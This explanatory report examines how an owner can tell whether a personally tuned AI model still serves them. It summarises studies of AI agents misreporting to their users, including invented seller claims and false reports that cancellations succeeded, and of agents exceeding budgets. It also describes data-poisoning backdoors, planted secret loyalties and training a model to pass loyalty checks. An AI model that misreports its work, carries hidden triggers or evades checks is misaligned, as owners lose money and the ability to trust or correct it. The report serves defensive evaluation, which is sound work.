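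Adding good data to bad can strengthen the bad data's effect, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Training the original model on 5,000 of these examples had no visible effect. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

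The likely reason is that the poisoned examples always contain both the number task and the name. Training on them alone gives the model no way to tell which of the two goes with German, and it tends to settle on the task. The clean examples contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for L, the share of the hidden trait that appears when the trigger is present:

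L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With 5,000 poisoned examples and the paper's illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, L is about 0.03 without clean data. It rises to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, but stays at 0.03 if those examples are unrelated.

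The effect also occurs with a more worrying trait. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on answers that cheated on small tasks, under a prompt that asked only for a passing grade. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. When only a fifth of the training examples were of this kind and the rest were honest answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the passing-grade prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal prompt barely changed.

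These results show how testing a doubtful batch of data could mislead an owner. The owner might sensibly train a test copy on that batch alone, find nothing wrong and add the batch to the archive. The owner's own messages might then supply the contrast that activates the poison, if they resemble the poison closely enough.

The risk to most private owners is probably still small. The researchers used small models and made the poisoned examples themselves, and in the number experiment Qwen3-8B needed about 500 of them to learn the behavior. Few strangers could get that many similar messages into one person's archive, but a public dataset that the owner adds, or a dishonest specialist hired to do the tuning, could easily supply them.

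Training only on what the owner wrote blocks the most obvious route to misuse. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify where data came from. They haven't tested this as a defence, but the German answers disappeared in all nine settings where they removed names. Removing names would make a personal archive less useful, because the model couldn't tell the bettor's brother from the bettor's landlord.

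### Secret loyalties

The most ambitious attack would give the model a secret loyalty to somebody else. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes several forms of this. The model might promote that person's interests whenever they conflict with the owner's, work harder for that person, or ignore its usual limits. In the mildest form, it would trust them more than they deserve. The bettor would then see only advice that always happened to favour one bookmaker.

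The essay is mainly about people who might use a disloyal model to seize political power, and it offers arguments rather than experiments. Some of its reasoning also applies to a private owner. Planting a loyalty requires access to the model's training. A developer can guard that access, and using it tends to leave traces in data and records. Fairly few parties are also likely to benefit. For the bettor, they would include the base model's developer, the host, anyone paid to do the tuning, and a few bookmakers. The model may also need a way to recognise the person it secretly serves, so an investigator could test for the loyalty by pretending to be that person. However, an attacker who expects these checks can train the model to pass them.

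A private owner is less able than a developer to check a model for loyalty to someone else, because they can inspect their own tuning data but not the records of how somebody else made the base model. The essay suggests that such a loyalty could also arise without anyone intending it, since characters in fiction are often loyal to their creators and a model may know which company made it. It gives the chatbot Grok as a possible example, because Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering a question.

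A deliberate attacker does share one difficulty with the owner, because "advance this person's interests" is a vague aim for both. The essay asks whether the model should obey the person's instructions or pursue their values, and whether it should follow the person who planted the loyalty as they were then or as they have since become. An attacker who gets this wrong will have taken the model from its owner but will not be able to rely on it.

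## How an owner can tell whether the model still serves them

An owner can't find a secret loyalty, or a more ordinary fault, by inspecting a model's weights, so they have to judge the model by what it does. Most people will ask themselves whether they are happy with it. That is enough to catch a model that keeps saying goodbye, but being happy with a model is weak evidence that it is doing them any good.

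### Happy with a worse deal

The most realistic test of this so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), because it used real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's answers went into a prompt for their agent, and the model's weights stayed the same. The agents, with $100 each, then traded on Slack without consulting their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The owners were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, although one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

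Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run counted. In two of the runs, each person's agent was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, they got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, and the median price in the market was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

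The owners' ratings showed almost none of this. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. They could see the results of all four runs when choosing, which an ordinary owner never can.

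With only 28 people, the true share who would prefer the Opus results could be between about 41% and 78%, so many of them may have noticed a difference. The participants were also volunteers from the company that made the models, trading things they wanted to get rid of. Still, the price differences were about a fifth of the median price, and the fairness ratings did not reflect them at all.

Simulations with larger purchases also find that weaker agents get worse terms. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over products including cars and houses. Weaker buyers paid a strong seller 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did, and 2% of a £20,000 car is £400. Weaker sellers earned 7% to 14% less against a strong buyer. Those models are old now, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, also found that a model's capability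 governs how much value it wins. Neither team asked owners whether they had noticed the worse terms, though a buyer who sees only one price has nothing to compare it with.

A person who tunes a small model at home and uses it to deal with companies that run large ones may well have the weaker agent. Training might narrow the gap. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of a small Qwen model so that it would guard its principal's private information and resist manipulation, and saw no decline on tests of mathematics and narrative reasoning. The benefit of better instructions is less clear. In Project Deal, telling an agent to haggle aggressively made no significant difference, but *Agentic Interactions* (2026) found that people differ considerably in how well they instruct an agent to pursue their goals.

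A model can complete a task without serving its owner well. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, from May 2026, tested four models on booking meetings and buying products for a user. They finished nearly every task, but when buying they gave the seller almost all the negotiable value. The benchmark also scores how the model went about the task, because a model that accepts the first offer sometimes gets a good deal by luck. GPT-4.1 was careless and got a poor price in 95% of the buying tasks. The three newer models negotiated diligently in about 90% of them but still got poor prices.

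### When the agent writes the report

Owners often know only what their agent tells them. For *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. Agents that had a user to consult misreported something to that user in about 13% of games. One pushed its user to accept a deal by saying the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said that. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Misreporting had almost no correlation with the payout, so an owner who looked only at the final price would miss it.

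In *SovereignPA-Bench*, Liu (2026) had 17 open models try to cancel services while the company put obstacles in their way. In 184 of the 440 failed attempts (42%), the agent told the user it had succeeded. That user would be satisfied until they saw the charge on their next bank statement. Both studies used simulated users and models that nobody had tuned to an owner, but anyone can easily guard against this problem by looking for the company's own confirmation instead of relying on the agent's summary.

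### Ratings now and regret later

Bad advice is harder to detect than a bad deal because advice has no price to compare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for what they call disempowerment potential. They use the term for conversations in which Claude might distort users' beliefs, make their value judgements for them or take over personal decisions, for instance by scripting a message to a partner. According to Anthropic's summary, severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

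The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up at a higher rate than average to those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The rate fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". But it stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it.

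The drop in ratings after regretted actions is less informative than it looks, because the classifier often recognised these cases by users saying they had regrets. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer. The result for false beliefs should worry an owner more, because if the bettor still believes in their system a month later, asking them again won't reveal that the model was wrong to encourage it.

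### Four checks

An owner can do better by collecting evidence that is harder for the model to influence.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with decisions the owner recorded beforehand | A model that doesn't choose as its owner would | New situations, and recorded decisions that were mistakes |
| The same test questions before and after tuning | Changes that came with the tuning, such as lost warnings | Faults the model already had, and questions nobody thought to ask |
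| The owner's verdict weeks later | Advice that pleased at first but turned out badly | False beliefs the owner still holds, and slow harm |
| Review by someone the model was not trained to please | Flattery, and blind spots that owner and model share | Whatever the reviewer can't see or doesn't understand about the owner |

To measure agreement, the bettor could write down decisions on calm days, such as what to do about a free-bet offer or a late bill, and keep them out of the training data. A handful isn't enough. Two agents in the Stanford class matched all ten of their students' votes, but if the true agreement rate is p, ten matches in a row have probability p¹⁰. The exact 95% interval extends down to the rate at which that probability is 2.5%:

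p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.69

A perfect score on ten decisions is therefore compatible with a model that gets almost one in three wrong. If the model agrees with 90% of 200 recorded decisions, the usual approximation gives a much narrower range:

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.90 ± 0.04

That is roughly 86% to 94%. The bettor shouldn't expect 100%, since people don't always repeat their own answers.

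A model that closely matches recorded decisions can also be easy to sway. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* prompted a model to vote on 35 shareholder proposals as the advisory firm ISS had done, and the model agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them. It changed its vote on one proposal after a section was added claiming that major investors supported such ideas. An owner could test for this by adding a sales pitch to some of the recorded cases.

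Agreement rates also give every decision equal weight. Suppose one model gets 20 of 200 decisions wrong, and each mistake costs its owner £2. Another gets only two wrong, but one costs £2 and the other is a payday loan that costs £900. The second model has the higher agreement rate, 99% compared with 90%, but its mistakes cost £902 rather than £40.

A test of 200 decisions has only about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of including an expensive mistake that happens once in 1,000 decisions. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 decisions, or five months of use for an assistant that makes 20 a day. Writing extra cases about loans, health, match nights and messages from strangers, and scoring them separately, is more practical. Even then, a model that gets 50 out of 50 right could still be wrong about 7% of the time, which is too often for a model with free access to a bank account.

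Comparing answers before and after tuning can reveal a change with fewer cases. Suppose the bettor asks 50 questions about money, and the model mentions the risks in 40 answers before tuning but only 31 afterwards. Eleven answers lost the warning, and two gained one. If tuning had no effect, each of those 13 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Answers vary from run to run, so asking each question several times makes the comparison more reliable. Some questions should mention that kick-off is in ten minutes, because a model can behave well in general but badly in one setting. Researchers' sycophancy tests and refusal benchmarks could supply more questions, though few of them would be about protecting the owner.

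To collect the bettor's later verdict, a program could pick 30 exchanges at random each month and show them to the bettor three weeks afterwards, along with what happened next. Random selection matters because people mostly remember the best and worst advice. If the bettor regrets six of the 30, the regret rate is 20%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 39%, so one month can reveal a serious problem but not a slight decline. The program should also show a bank statement, which may correct a mistaken belief that time alone would not. The verdict also helps interpret the agreement score, because a model that copies the bettor faithfully can keep making choices the bettor regrets.

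An outside reviewer could be a debt adviser, a friend or a partner. The bettor's brother knows the bettor well but isn't neutral, because he enjoys the betting evenings. If 5% of exchanges are bad, a reviewer who reads 40 at random has an 87% chance of seeing at least one of them, but the chance falls to 33% if only 1% are bad. The owner shouldn't train the model on the reviewer's verdicts, or it will learn to please the reviewer as well. For the same reason, the test questions should stay out of the training data.

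### Making mistakes correctable

These checks find problems late, so an owner also needs to limit what can go wrong in the meantime. For spending, the most a model can lose is easy to calculate:

largest loss = daily limit × days until the owner notices

With a limit of £30 a day and a monthly review, that is £900. With a weekly review it is £210.

The bank should enforce an owner's spending limit, because the model may not. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, AI buyers exceeded their budgets at rates from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the model. Buyers with larger budgets also tended to bargain less hard. An owner might therefore set the limit on the card and not tell the model how much money is in the account.

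A model's questions help most when the owner gives real answers. Pan and colleagues found that agents with a user to consult won payouts 13.7% higher on average than agents with only a written description of the same preferences. Payouts rose by 7.0% when the agent consulted the user at the start but got only passive replies afterwards. They did not rise when the user never said more than "I'll leave it to you". A capable model played these users, so a tired human owner might add less.

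A model that asked about everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. Liu counts a question as necessary when the user's wishes are unclear, when a service needs a detail that the user wants to control, or when the price is above a set threshold. The models that served users best tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions. These criteria are sensible, but owners can't count on a model to follow them, since agents gave out a controlled detail without asking in 22% of episodes. A rule made in advance worked better in the cancellation tests. No agent accepted an offer designed to keep the user as a customer when the user had ruled out such offers, but without that instruction four models accepted offers or agreed to pause the service. This gives some reason to think the bettor's Sunday rule would work.

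Too much human control can also make the result worse. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) had 243 people bargain in groups of three with different kinds of AI help. More of them preferred an adviser (44%) than a delegate (19%), but groups gained significantly more only when they could delegate, because people who received advice often changed or ignored better proposals. The study measured gains for the group, not for each person, so it doesn't show what is best for one owner, but its results are still a reason to require approval only for steps that are expensive or hard to undo.

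The model could act on its own when the owner will still have time to reconsider, as with drafting an email, buying a refundable ticket or scheduling a payment for tomorrow, and ask before it sends a message or places a bet. Before approving an order, the owner should look at the shop's own page, because the model's description of it may be wrong.

The owner should save the original weights, a dated copy of each later version and the data that went into it. Suppose there are twelve monthly copies and December's fails a test. Testing June's copy shows whether the fault appeared by June or later. Repeatedly halving the range this way finds the month in at most four tests, provided the fault persisted once it appeared. The owner can then go back to the last good copy, if whoever hosts the model has kept it.

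Restoring an earlier version of the model doesn't recover the money the faulty version lost or reverse the opinions it changed. An owner whose standards have shifted may even prefer the faulty version, and the decisions they recorded before the shift are the best protection against that.

### Owners who stop checking

Delegating can wear down the skills that checking requires, as it did for the cancer specialists who lost expertise while working with AI. Sharma and colleagues note that someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill but is no less able to see the world accurately or act on their values. Similarly, forgetting how to lay out a formal letter does the bettor little harm, but forgetting how to read a bank statement is worse because they need that skill to judge the model.

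Delegating more also leaves the owner less attention for each task. Suppose the bettor hands over 100 tasks a month, the model gets 5% of them wrong, and the bettor catches 80% of the errors, so one a month gets through. A year later the model gets only 1% wrong, so the bettor trusts it with 1,000 tasks a month and checks them less closely, catching 30% of the errors. Now seven a month get through. The model's error rate has fallen by four-fifths, but the bettor is worse off unless the extra help is worth more than the extra mistakes.

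Owners can test how well they check the model's work. A friend could plant ten errors in a batch of drafts, such as a wrong amount or an invented appointment, and count how many the owner finds. Finding only six would be a warning, though with so few errors the owner's true detection rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The bettor could also work out their own budget every few months before looking at the model's version. This is more common sense than a tested method, but it keeps them in practice and gives them a budget to compare with the model's.

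### Who could do the checking

Few people will want to write 200 test cases. The specialist who tunes a model could write them, but would then be evaluating their own work. A consumer group or an independent tester would have less reason to be generous. The owner could also use an untuned model from another developer to run the tests and flag changed answers cheaply, although it may share some of the tuned model's tendency to flatter.

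Any reviewer will see private conversations, so people who already have duties of confidentiality, such as lawyers and doctors, are better suited to the role. Erickson notes that no fiduciary duty like theirs currently extends to conversational AI, so owners can't assume that a company is checking on their behalf.

A technically minded owner could run several public tests before and after tuning. SocialReasoning-Bench is open source, and Microsoft also offers it on its Foundry platform. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) provides 75 cases that test whether an agent stays loyal to its principal without refusing that principal's reasonable requests. HumaneBench, which ForkLog describes, tests whether models put users' well-being first. Of the 15 models tested, 67% began taking harmful actions when given a simple prompt to ignore human interests. But these tests use invented people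 and general standards, so they can't show whether a model serves this bettor.

Anthropic let outside researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each analyse roughly 250,000 real conversations from April and May 2026, and limited its own right to review what the researchers wrote. This is a good way to arrange independent review, but it covers only a company's hosted product. There seems to be no equivalent service for private owners who run a copy on a home computer. For now, the bettor's best option is probably a debt adviser willing to read 40 randomly chosen exchanges alongside the bank statements.
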